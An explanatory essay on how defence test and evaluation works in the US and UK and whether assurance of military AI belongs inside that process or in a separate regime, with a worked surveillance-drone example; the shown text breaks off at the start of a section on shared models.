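# Testing military AI within existing defence test and evaluation, or under a separate regime

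## How defence testing works and what AI assurance asks of it

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Defence ministries do this before they put weapons, vehicles and software into service, and the larger ones have permanent agencies for it. Specialists disagree about whether this process is enough for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would add AI requirements to the test plans that programmes already write. Others would give AI its own rules, reviewers or approvals. A third group considers both approaches too slow and would put systems into use early and test them there. This section explains what the existing process does, who runs it and who can stop a weapon that fails, starting with the United States because it publishes its rules in unusual detail.

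### From requirement to fielding

An army that wants an armoured troop carrier with no AI in it states a need, such as carrying nine soldiers over soft ground and protecting them from mines. A programme office, the team that buys, develops and sustains the vehicle, turns the need into specifications and contracts. The instruction that governs much of what follows, the Department of Defense's (now Department of War's) *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also requires the programme manager to set up a joint test team at the start. The team includes testers, users, safety officers, intelligence staff and specialists in fields such as cyber security, statistics and AI.

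The team's main product is the test and evaluation master plan or, on faster programmes, a test strategy. *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, says the plan must include at least the objectives and measures for each kind of test, a schedule, entry and exit criteria, the resources needed and the funding sources. The plan also contains a table that pairs each coming decision with the data the decision-maker will need. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), describes the plan as an agreement between the programme manager and the testers on what to test and why. A measure left out of the plan will probably not get a test event or a budget, which is why much of the argument about AI concerns what goes into it.

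A military service approves the plan for any programme that the Pentagon does not oversee directly. The other programmes go on an oversight list, which had 173 programmes in 2025 according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. For programmes listed for operational or live-fire testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office) must approve those parts of the plan. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental part for one class of the largest programmes. For other programmes under developmental oversight, the Under Secretary can only advise the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead.

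Developmental testing comes first. The contractor and government engineers drive the carrier round a track, record what breaks, change the suspension and drive it again. They want to find faults and check the carrier against its specifications while changes are still cheap. A chief developmental tester coordinates the work for the programme manager, and a government test agency usually leads it. Bad results at this stage cause delays and add costs, but no outside official has to act on them.

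Operational testing, by contrast, checks whether ordinary soldiers can do their job with the vehicle. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Effectiveness concerns the mission, while suitability covers whatever keeps the carrier usable from week to week, such as reliability, maintenance, training and crew workload. Each service has an operational test agency for this, and the Army's also does developmental testing. The agency sends soldiers trained on the carrier on mock missions against an opposing force, with jamming and cyberattacks where an enemy would use them. The soldiers drive vehicles from a small first production run, which the U.S. Code limits to the minimum needed for these tests and certain other purposes. The manufacturer's staff may take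 part only in jobs they would also do in a war.

The U.S. Code requires live-fire testing of vehicles, missiles and shells. Testers load a vehicle with its normal fuel and explosives, then attack it with the munitions it would probably meet in combat, mainly to assess harm to the people inside. They fire missiles and shells at realistic targets. These tests must happen early enough for designers to correct any flaws they reveal. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how else the department will judge the system.

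Testers also use simulations, because ranges cannot stage some conditions. Before its results count, a simulation must go through verification, which checks that it was built to specification, validation, which checks it against the real world, and accreditation, the official finding that its results are acceptable for a particular use. The operational test agency accredits simulations that support its own evaluation, and only for the stated part of the operating envelope. The envelope is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which there is evidence that it does. By law, an assessment based only on modelling does not count as the operational test that a major weapon needs before full production.

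*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to field a system from testing and evaluation. In its terms, testing generates data, evaluation judges the data against criteria, and the determination to field weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. An official outside the test organisation usually makes that determination. A tester can therefore do everything right and still see a poor system fielded, possibly for good reasons.

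Testing resumes if the carrier, its mission or the threat it faces changes while it is in service. The Department of Defense calls this follow-on operational testing and asks for more of it, on a more flexible schedule, for software-heavy and AI-enabled systems.

### What the independent tester can stop

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after years of complaints that the services judged their own purchases too leniently. Presumably, the concern was that a programme office is responsible for cost and schedule, and an honest operational test can disrupt both. GAO's earlier audit of the same title, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that weapon programmes still regularly start with unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in testing.

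The law therefore makes the Director independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The President appoints a civilian to the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director may give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's clearance. The Director may also advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it, which keeps the office from judging designs it helped to shape. The office still depends on the programme under test to pay for the tests, and it lost much of its civilian staff in 2025.

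The U.S. Code lets the Director hold up a major programme at two points. Operational testing cannot begin until the Director has approved the test plan, including its projected funding, in writing. The programme cannot move from its small first production run to full-rate production until the testing is complete and the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress have received the Director's report. In that report, the Director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.

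The Director's opinion need not be favourable. The Secretary may still order a thousand carriers after reading that they break down every forty miles. Limited disclosure restrains the Secretary, because the committees must receive the report in exactly the same form. The Director also cannot veto early use. If the department sends a major system into operations before the full-rate decision, the law requires only a report as soon as practicable afterwards.

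So the strongest legal check in American defence testing applies to a manufacturing step, which suits hardware such as a troop carrier. AI software has no production line to hold up, because copies cost almost nothing, and the duty to test software before fielding rests mainly on departmental policy, which a Secretary can rewrite without Congress.

### Faster routes and lighter duties

In January 2020 the Pentagon reorganised its buying rules into several acquisition pathways, so that a programme could choose a process to fit what it was buying. Three of these pathways matter most for AI.

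| Pathway | Typical use | Operational testing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large, long programmes such as ships, aircraft and vehicles | An initial operational test before full-rate production |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototypes, and quick fielding of fairly mature technology | An operational demonstration, as demanding as an initial operational test if the product goes straight into lasting service |
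| Software | Code that must reach users within a year of funding and then at least yearly | An initial operational test before fielding, with a lighter assessment possible for less critical releases |

On the software pathway, test agencies should also take part in development, as far as their resources allow. They watch the developers' automated tests, judge which results they can trust and reuse, and note what is missing. A fourth pathway, for urgent needs, can put equipment in the field in under two years and leaves part of the assessment until after deployment.

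Overseers worry most about the middle tier. Departmental policy requires a listed programme to have a test strategy approved by DOT&E before it formally enters the pathway. But a programme is listed only if it meets the legal definition of a major programme or the Director chooses to add it. In its 2026 report, GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to guarantee oversight of middle-tier programmes. DOT&E staff told the auditors that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO's published summary gives no example of a service doing this, but recent policy adds weight to the concern. In November 2025, as GAO noted, the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements across the board.

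### The British arrangement

British testing follows much the same order, but different offices run it and the law requires less of it. Project teams in the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation plan development trials with the contractor, and a private company, QinetiQ, runs many of the ranges under a long-term agreement. The Navy, Army and Air Force have trials units that try equipment in realistic use. Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E, whose report must reach the legislature before full production can start. It relies more on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, which regulators inside the ministry can challenge. British officials write about AI in a similar way. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the ministry's science laboratory, starts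 from the argument that someone has to make and treats tests as one source of evidence for it.

### What a trained model changes

Suppose the troop carrier also had a camera and software that marks enemy vehicles on the commander's screen. If programmers had written that software as rules, a tester could take a requirement, find the code that implements it and check that code. Dstl describes this as a flow down from concise intent to precise requirements. Low-level behaviour is easy to test, and the chain of requirements connects it to the purpose of the whole system.

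A trained model breaks the chain because it is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a model to label pictures, a program gives it a picture with a known label, measures how far the model's output is from that label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds over many thousands of pictures, the model labels pictures fairly reliably, but no person has written down how it does so.

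An engineer can still read the code that runs the model, but it would look much the same whatever the model had learned to recognise. The behaviour depends on millions of weights, and nobody can read those and say what the model will do with a burnt-out tank under a camouflage net. Researchers can work out parts of what goes on inside such models, but not enough to replace testing. Richard and colleagues note that developers of the largest general-purpose models cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so evaluation relies mainly on observing how the models respond to selected inputs. Such observation is always incomplete, and some abilities and faults may be discovered only after deployment.

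A second difficulty, perhaps the more awkward one for a test planner, is that training data partially expresses the requirements, as Dstl puts it. If the data contains no vehicles in snow, the model has no such examples to learn from, even though nobody decided that the camera need not work in winter. A reviewer who reads only the written specification will miss this, so the reviewer also has to examine the data, including who labelled it and how.

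Test data needs similar care. Testing a model on its own training pictures is, in Dstl's comparison, like examining a student who has already seen the answers. Using pictures unrelated to the training set is no better, like setting a history of art paper for someone who studied French. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction partly addresses this by requiring programme managers to appoint a trusted agent, who works with the test organisations to identify the datasets needed for independent testing of an AI-enabled system.

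### The parts of an assurance case

AI assurance is the work of giving decision-makers justified confidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Much of that confidence comes from test results. Some can also come from evidence of how the developer built the system, such as records showing that several people labelled each picture and that someone reviewed their disagreements.

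An assurance case sets all this out so that a sceptic can attack it. Richard and colleagues divide it into three parts. The claims state what must hold for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. An invented case for the camera might run:

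> **Claim:** The model marks at least 95% of enemy vehicles within two kilometres by day on open ground.
> **Evidence and argument:** It marked 970 of 1,000 in field trials, which used the cameras the unit will use and the terrain and vehicle types it will meet.

The arithmetic is sound. With 1,000 independent sightings, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so a score of 97% meets the 95% requirement. The rest of the argument can be challenged. A thousand frames filmed on one afternoon would not be independent sightings. If the enemy starts to hang netting over its vehicles, the second half of the argument fails even though the trial result is unchanged. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases like this, where claims and evidence are both present but nobody has examined the step between them.

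Conventional testing depends on the same step, but testers can usually leave it unstated. The carrier in the operational test came off the production line that will build the rest, and soldiers like its future crews drove it. The rules on production-representative vehicles, trained users and realistic threats exist largely to justify this step. For a trained model, somebody has to make an equivalent argument about data as well, and the present master plan was not designed for that. Dstl adds, as a useful test of good faith, that a team that has found no evidence against its system has probably not looked hard enough.

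### From integration to separation

A ministry that accepts all this still has to decide where the AI work should go. The smallest change is to add the camera's measures, datasets and retest conditions to the carrier's existing master plan, with the usual agencies running the tests and the usual officials approving them. American policy already leans towards this approach, as the Department of Defense manual on master plans refers programmes with AI-enabled systems to a dedicated AI testing manual for the details.

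A ministry can also keep a specialist AI layer, a group of experts who develop methods, build tools and advise on particular test plans but cannot refuse one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has this role on paper. It issues guidance on testing AI and coordinates common tools with the test offices. There is a precedent in cyber security, where the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a specialist manual with its own procedures, issued under the general instruction on testing.

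An approval gate is a bigger step. The carrier would go through ordinary testing, and an AI reviewer would also have to sign before anyone fielded the camera. Defence already has gates of this sort. A system that exchanges data outside its own service, or an upgrade to such a system, needs an interoperability certificate from a separate test command before it is fielded. An AI gate would therefore be familiar in form, though interoperability is much easier to specify than acceptable behaviour by a trained model.

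A wholly separate regime is at the far end of the range, with its own law, reviewers and perhaps test facilities. The ordinary testers would assess the carrier, while the AI authority assessed the camera. Someone would still have to assess the two working together while a tired commander watches the screen.

The first two arrangements are forms of integration, because every decision stays within the ordinary test process. Separation begins when someone outside that process can withhold approval. Most real proposals fall between the two extremes, and one ministry can use several arrangements at once. For example, a maintenance-scheduling tool might go through the normal test plan while a target-recognition model has to pass a gate.

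## The case for testing AI inside the existing process

People who want AI assurance to stay inside ordinary defence testing mostly accept that trained models are hard to test, but they doubt that another institution would make it easier. Alison Stevenson, a director general at the British Ministry of Defence, made a mild version of this argument in the foreword to *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which the ministry treats as its principal policy framework for adopting AI. She wrote that adopting novel technology is "not a new challenge for Defence", which already has lines of accountability and controls throughout the life of its equipment. In the cover note, officials ask defence organisations to "update and adapt their existing, robust governance structures and assurance processes" and not to create needless duplicates.

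The fullest American statement of this case is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at CDAO, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. They want developers to add AI assurance to the safety, cyber and test work that a programme already does, and to reuse the results of that work wherever they can. They do not think the present process is good enough. Four arguments support their approach, though some are stronger than others.

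### What a commander needs to know

1. A commander has to decide whether a unit should rely on a system for a mission.
2. The outcome depends on the crew, the display, the radio link and the enemy as well as on the model.
3. A test of the model alone leaves all of those out.
4. So the commander needs evidence about the whole system in the hands of its users, which is what operational testers already gather.

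DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, built a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. It then put the program in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot aboard who could disable it and take over. In 2025, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that test pilots switched the program off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited the researchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. No simulator score could have predicted this, because the simulation did not include a pilot aboard the program's aircraft who might be alarmed by how it flew.

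The case supports its premises well, but its conclusion rules out only regimes that test the model alone. A specialist body could still examine the model first and pass its findings to the operational testers.

### Testers with powers and ranges

1. A tester needs access to a programme, independence from it and somewhere realistic to run trials. Otherwise the programme can steer the results or ignore them.
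2. The existing testers have all this. The law shields DOT&E from acquisition officials, and the service test agencies have ranges, opposing forces and soldiers to take part.
3. A new AI body would have to win the same things from Congress and the services, probably over several years.
4. So it is quicker to teach the testers about AI than to turn AI specialists into a test organisation.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, broadly agrees about the testers. At the same event as Wallin, he said that nobody in the world tests better than the American services. But he was praising their testing of hardware and of software that developers upgrade in blocks every couple of years, which leaves time to test each block fully. AI updates may arrive within hours or days, and he thought the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test them. He suggested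 that in a war, some of the work might have to move from central test facilities to qualified testers inside combat units.

Much depends on whether AI testing expertise or legal independence is scarcer. If good AI testers are rare but can be trained, the existing agencies should take them on, because legal independence is slow to create. But if the agencies cannot hire or keep such people, their powers will not help them judge a model.

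### One official to answer for the decision

1. A decision to field a system trades one risk against another, including the risk that soldiers go without it.
2. AI faults change the other risks, so nobody can weigh them properly on their own.
3. A reviewer who answers only for AI takes the blame for an AI failure and none for a delay.
4. So one official, responsible for the whole mission, should weigh all the evidence together.

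Engineers can, for example, set a target-recognition model's detection threshold so that it flags a vehicle when it is fairly confident or only when it is very confident. The lower threshold detects more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how busy the operator is, what other sensors the unit has and what happens after a false report. An AI reviewer would have to know the mission to judge this, and would then be making a decision that belongs to the commander.

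Britain's JSP 936 follows this reasoning closely. The people who own a risk must judge whether the evidence about an AI system is adequate, and keep judging it throughout the system's life. Confidence in the system must match how much users rely on it. The ministry's ordinary risk policy still governs how risk owners manage the risk. But JSP 936 also introduces the beginnings of a second line of approval. Whenever the AI component carries a major risk, an AI governance chain should agree the reasons for using AI instead of an older technology. Each large part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

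Kapusta and colleagues point to differences in vocabulary, a more mundane obstacle. Cyber specialists write about threats and exploits, and safety engineers about hazards and mishaps. Ethics and legal offices have their own terms, and even "model" can mean different things in different fields. A single decision-maker who receives three reports in three vocabularies may be unable to combine them.

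The third premise is the weak point, because it also applies to the accountable official. That official can easily come to treat a doubtful test result as one more delay, and DOT&E's independence guards against that pressure. Supporters of integration reply that the tester should be free to report the evidence, while a named person makes the decision and takes the blame for it. This reply is fair if the tester was also free to examine the model.

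### Repeated tests and unchecked gaps

1. AI faults often cross the boundaries between safety, security and performance.
2. Separate reviewers repeat the tests that they both need, and each may leave a borderline problem to the other.
3. Each approval gives the other reviewer a reason to relax.
4. So a second process costs time and may even lower the chance that somebody finds a fault.

Kapusta and colleagues give a scenario in which a robot passes separate security and safety reviews despite a dangerous weakness. A security team tries to break into the robot's software but never considers that someone might alter what the robot sees. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether a printed pattern stuck to a wall could make the robot swerve into a person. Kapusta and colleagues add that separate review cycles can force developers to repeat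 tests or write several slightly different reports for parallel offices.

The claim about waste is easy to believe, but the claim about relaxing depends on how far reviewers slacken when they know that somebody else will look. Suppose, for illustration, that one thorough reviewer catches 80% of serious faults and misses 20%. Two equally thorough reviewers working independently would together miss only 4%, which is a strong argument for having a second one. But if each trusts the other and catches only half, they miss 25% between them, and the ministry would have done better with one thorough reviewer. The break-even point is about 55% each. Kapusta and colleagues offer a scenario of reviewers slackening, but they don't measure how far it goes.

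Their scenario is also a problem for their own argument, because the security team and the safety board both belong to the present process, which already divides a system among specialists who rarely share findings. An AI office would add another division, but keeping AI inside existing testing would not by itself remove the old ones.

Kapusta and colleagues propose a single assurance case for the whole system. Its top-level claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life, as long as it stays within its defined scope. Developers split this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs. They then test and fix the system repeatedly until the relevant people accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals and after any major change. Existing safety and cyber reports become evidence in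 the case, and developers write new documents only for topics those reports don't cover, such as attacks that deceive the model. Kapusta and colleagues do not specify who should accept the case, and they concede that programmes will need more detail to apply it.

### What the current rules require

The Pentagon's written policy already goes a long way towards integrating AI testing into the existing process. DOT&E issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on 9 December. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway.

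Planners have the longest list of duties. The master plan or test strategy must contain a data card for each dataset, recording where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is for. It must also contain a short model card describing what the model can do, where it fails and how it scored. The scores include accuracy, precision (the share of the model's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets that it flags). Planners must explain how they will judge the human and the machine as a team, handle safety, and detect changes that call for new tests once the system is in service. They set their own pass marks because the manual has none.

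The manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set, which nobody may use to judge operational performance. Developers then adjust the model's settings on a validation set from the same population. A shared test set lets developers and government testers measure the finished model on the same examples. The test organisations keep an independent set to themselves. It shares no examples with the other sets and includes conditions absent from the training data. Testers should enlarge it over time.

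Testers can do little of this without access, so the programme manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations also help write contract terms that provide access to the trained weights and the training method.

Operational testers must then examine the model as part of the complete system. They measure whether users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. They must also state how closely the test data resembles the real operating environment. Live-fire and survivability testers must include deliberate attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its data or deceiving it with altered inputs. Supporters of integration should like the wording, which favours testing the whole system. Tests of the integrated system must cover a set list of items,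 whereas tests of the model by itself "may include" its list.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. DOT&E promised to add both once test procedures matured. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of policies, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the manual with no recorded change.

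Developmental testers, who work earlier in a system's life, have two guidebooks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) concedes that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, partly because small changes in input can alter a model's output and developers change models quickly. It advises testers to join a project while developers are still training the model, and to help shape the requirements and the plan for how soldiers will use the system. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a component meets a specification. Software that only follows written rules needs none of this, even if its makers call it AI. This guidebook, too, leaves generative AI to a later edition.

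The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, but not decision aids. It notes that when nobody is controlling the machine, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its methods include assurance cases, trials on cheaper surrogate vehicles, and runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the complex software and intervenes if it strays outside safe limits.

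CDAO supplies a third set of advice. Its test strategy frameworks divide the work into four categories:

- Model testing measures the trained model on data, apart from the machine that will carry it.
- Systems integration testing checks that the model still works with the real sensors, processors and networks.
- Human-systems integration testing asks whether people can use the result well.
- Operational testing puts the whole system into realistic missions.

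DOT&E and the service agencies routinely handle the last category, and the other three lead up to it. A programme can therefore fit all four into the test events it would hold anyway.

The office became the Super Intelligence Office in late 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that its redesigned website no longer describes the office's structure or names more than two of its leaders. The head of the office said that existing programmes would continue, and the new term does not change existing regulations.

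| Document | Force | Latest evidence that it stands |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding on the services and defence agencies | On the official list in July 2026 |
| AI-enabled systems guidebook | Advice | In the Defense Acquisition University's change log in June 2026, with no replacement |
| Autonomous systems guidebook | Advice | On the same university's website, though missing from the June 2026 log |
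| CDAO test frameworks | Advice | On offer from the office in July 2026, before the change of name |

The log is DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which records major updates to acquisition policy. CDAO listed the frameworks on its resources page alongside software tools for testing models.

### A surveillance drone, stage by stage

In a hypothetical example, two soldiers carry a small drone and launch it by hand. Its camera feeds a trained model, which draws a box round anything it classifies as an armoured vehicle. The operator decides whether to report the sighting. The drone carries no weapon and follows a route the operator sets, so the February guidebook fits it better than the September one. The figures below are invented.

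The army first writes that the drone should spot armour reliably, which nobody can test. The testers then help it add numbers to the requirements document. The model must flag at least 90% of the armoured vehicles in view and raise no more than five false flags an hour, from 300 metres up, by day, over farmland and villages. This stage produces a written operating envelope and a record that the testers think they can find enough vehicles, ranges and flying hours to check it, but no performance data.

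New clauses in the contract then give the government the training data, the trained weights and a description of the training method. A tester learns from the supplier's data card that most of the pictures show desert ranges around midday. The army plans to use the drone over farmland, so the tester has useful evidence before anyone has flown it.

The test strategy includes the data card, the first model card, the measures and a plan for trials with operators. On a large programme, planners would revise it at each major decision point. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes them starting with a method for evaluating the design, adding a fuller framework later and updating the plan again before the last milestone. The drone's planners can also start with a rough plan and add detail later. Meanwhile, the test agency and the programme's trusted agent film farmland in winter and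 lock the images away as the independent set.

Developmental testers now try the model by itself on 2,000 pictures from the shared test set. Half show an armoured vehicle and half show something else. The full-sized model flags 97% of the armoured vehicles, but it is too large for the drone's processor, so engineers compress it. The manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of compression. The compressed model flags 95% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other pictures. That makes 950 correct flags and 20 false ones, a precision of 98%. These figures go into the model card, with a breakdown by terrain and light.

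The airframe adds new problems, because vibration blurs the picture and the radio link delays it. If the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and a box arrives one second late, it can sit 17 metres from the vehicle it is meant to mark. The integration test report records the delay, the engineers correct for it, and the testers run the same flights again.

Then the operators try it, and the impressive precision disappears. In the test pictures half the vehicles were armoured. On a real flight perhaps one in a hundred will be. Over 50 flying hours, in which the drone passes 10,000 vehicles, the calculation runs:

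- 100 are armoured, and the model flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the model wrongly flags 2% of them, which is 198.
- The operator sees 293 flags, of which 95, or about a third, are correct.

The model still meets both parts of the requirement, with about four false flags an hour. But operators who find that two flags in three are wrong will start dismissing flags. If they dismiss one correct flag in five, crews report 76 of the 100 armoured vehicles, even though the model found 95. With the flags off, the same crews report only 60. The evidence from this stage consists of measurements for operators with the flags on and off, as specified in the human-machine section of the test strategy.

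For the operational test, the agency plans cases near the system's operating limits: dusk, netting, wooden decoys, and painted patterns designed to fool the model. Soldiers fly the drone on mock missions while an opposing force hides its vehicles. The agency also runs the fielded version of the model on the locked-away winter pictures. Deciding how many sightings it needs before it can trust the percentages is a separate statistical problem. In its report, the agency states whether units with the drone found and reported the enemy better than units without it, and in which conditions the benefit disappeared.

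One official receives that report together with the evidence on cost, safety and cyber security, and nobody approves the AI separately. The official may reasonably accept a drone whose flags are mostly wrong, because crews find more armour with it than without it. A reviewer who looked only at the model might have approved it because of its 98% precision, which would be the wrong reason, or refused it after seeing precision fall to a third.

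After fielding, the sustainment plan covers the AI. It lists the events that trigger new tests, such as a new camera, a retrained model or a month in which operators reject far more flags than usual. Under the plan, the unit's logs serve as evidence, and the previous version of the model stays ready in case a new one performs worse.

The example favours integration on the main point, because the most important fact about the drone came from the operators and only a test of the whole system could have revealed it. But the result also depended heavily on a conscientious team, since the model would have met its written requirement even if the programme had skipped the flights with operators.

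### Reforms to the existing test enterprise

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) sets out what the Pentagon would have to change for integration to work well. None of its eight recommendations would add a new approval.

Half of them concern the period before formal testing. The department should identify the projects that need special attention by their characteristics, and stop relying on a general definition of AI or on what suppliers choose to report. A broad definition would include old, well-understood software, while a supplier might not mention that a component contains a trained model. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and wants contracts to require disclosure. It would also place operators with developers early, while the design is easy to change, and have developers consider from the start whether operators can understand why a system acts as it does. The dogfighting program had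 problems because it left this too late.

The other half concern the testers. Policy offices should turn principles such as "equitable" into quantities that testers can measure, and publish worked cases so that testers gain the kind of experience they already have with crewed aircraft. Contractors and testers should share validated simulation tools. Today, separate teams may each build their own. Programme offices should keep revising their measures in discussion with testers and operators, because a good technical score may not mean success on a mission. In the drone example, that discussion would have led them to set a target for the crew instead of the model.

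The last recommendation is to loosen test safety rules for uncrewed systems. The rules were developed around crewed vehicles, where a failure can kill the people inside. CNAS argues that when an uncrewed system crashes, the main losses are money and time, so ranges could allow riskier trials and testers could learn more from them. That seems right for a hand-launched drone over an empty range, but less obviously right for a large autonomous vehicle with people nearby.

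According to the magazine, Wallin also warned against "lumping everything together", which would put an AI system for personnel records through the same process as a weapon. An integrated process can avoid this because planners already adjust tests to what a system does. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, recommended a senior champion for AI testing within the existing structure.

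Funding is the obvious difficulty. Shared simulators, better datasets and operators on loan to developers all cost money but mostly benefit later programmes, so a programme manager with a fixed budget has little reason to pay for them.

### Guidance that a programme can skip

Supporters of integration reject a separate gate because they expect the decision-maker to receive the AI evidence through the ordinary documents. Their view therefore fails if a programme office can leave that evidence out and still field its system.

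Both guidebooks and the CDAO frameworks are advice, and the September guidebook states that it "is not a directive". *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces the specific expectations for testing AI on the software pathway to supplementary CDAO guidance, not to the pathway's own rules. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, and its request to adapt existing processes is a "should". Its cover note describes the document as in many ways an ideal end state, and lets teams that cannot yet comply plan how to get there.

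The manual is stricter, but it applies unevenly. DOT&E reviews exceptions to it only for programmes on the oversight list. The drone would probably not be on that list, so the service that wants the drone would also decide whether its test plan was good enough. The manual does not cover programmes that buy generative models, which have only general test policy and advice to follow.

Supporters can reply that this is a fault in the wording, which the department can correct without a new institution. Somebody already has to approve every test plan, and if the rules required that person to refuse any plan for an AI system that lacked a data card, an independent test set and trials with operators, the guidance would no longer be optional. A separate gate would depend on policy from the same department, so a Secretary willing to let programmes skip a model card could also waive the gate.

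Supporters of the existing process can add that some of the advice should remain non-binding for now. Methods for testing AI change quickly, and both guidebooks anticipate revisions. A rule requiring today's methods might force testers to keep using them after finding better ones.

The reply is convincing for large programmes, where DOT&E can refuse a plan and has its own reasons to. It is much less convincing for the drone, because a compulsory data card would help only if the service were willing to reject a poor one, and the service is in a hurry to get the drone. To close that gap, someone outside the service would have to check at least a sample of the smaller programmes and have the power to send a plan back. DOT&E could do this by adding more of them to its list, which would keep the work inside the existing process, but the office may not have the staff.

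## The case for a separate AI assurance regime

The outside reviewer who can send back a small programme's test plan need not work for DOT&E. Advocates of a separate regime would give the job to AI specialists, and some would let them reject a system outright. They point out that one general-purpose model may be used in many systems without belonging to any programme, and that judging training data takes skills that test range staff lack. They add that a test score cannot show whether a weapon is lawful or under proper human control, and that a programme office will seldom reject its own product.

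Few proponents of separate AI assurance want a fully separate regime. A committee advising the Air Force asked for a senior champion with money and authority. Congress has ordered a common assessment framework, which AI officials will write. The Pentagon has a review that can stop an autonomous weapon, but it relies on evidence from the ordinary testers. None of these arrangements would have one authority test a drone's camera and another test its airframe.

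### What the Air Force lacked in 2023

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that test processes that had worked well for most aircraft and weapons for 70 years were not designed for AI and "consequently fail".

An aircraft passes developmental testing, moves on to operational testing and returns to developmental testing if it fails. A trained model never reaches a comparable end point, because it will meet conditions that its training data lacked. When it fails in those conditions, engineers have to notice the failure, retrain the model on the new examples and test it again on both old and new conditions. To make this possible, the aircraft must record what its sensors saw in a form that developers can train on, and someone must get the recordings back to them. Most commercial tools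 for this work are designed for a fast, constant connection, which a forward unit often lacks in a war.

The committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The few examples it knew of, such as Project Maven, which applied AI to surveillance imagery, had been added to larger systems after fielding and outside the normal acquisition process. DOT&E had published no formal guidance on AI. One of its officials told the committee that its trusted test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had nothing equally reliable to replace them. The committee judged that DOT&E lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its own plans.

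The committee's recommendations were less drastic than its diagnosis. It wanted a general or senior civilian, with authority delegated by the Secretary of the Air Force, to champion AI testing and set priorities for the computing it needs. Leaders would fund continuous testing from design through to sustainment, and the service would use CDAO's playbooks until DOT&E published its own rules. The committee also agreed with DOT&E that a system able to kill, or to lead directly to killing, should pass a short operational test before anyone fields a substantive update to its AI. The existing test organisations would do all this work, and the committee expected them to catch up fairly quickly if their leaders provided the money and people.

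The 2024 manual and the two 2025 guidebooks have since addressed most of the complaint about missing guidance, except for generative AI. The complaint about skills and equipment remains more relevant, because new guidance does not provide training or aircraft recorders. The study offers limited support for a separate regime, because the people who found the existing process failing wanted to rebuild it.

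### One model in many programmes

The argument that shared models need a separate regime has grown stronger since then. An army might use one large language model to summarise intelligence, draft orders and answer mechanics' questions. Each use may have a programme office and a test plan, but no office is responsible for the model itself, which the department has probably bought from a commercial developer.

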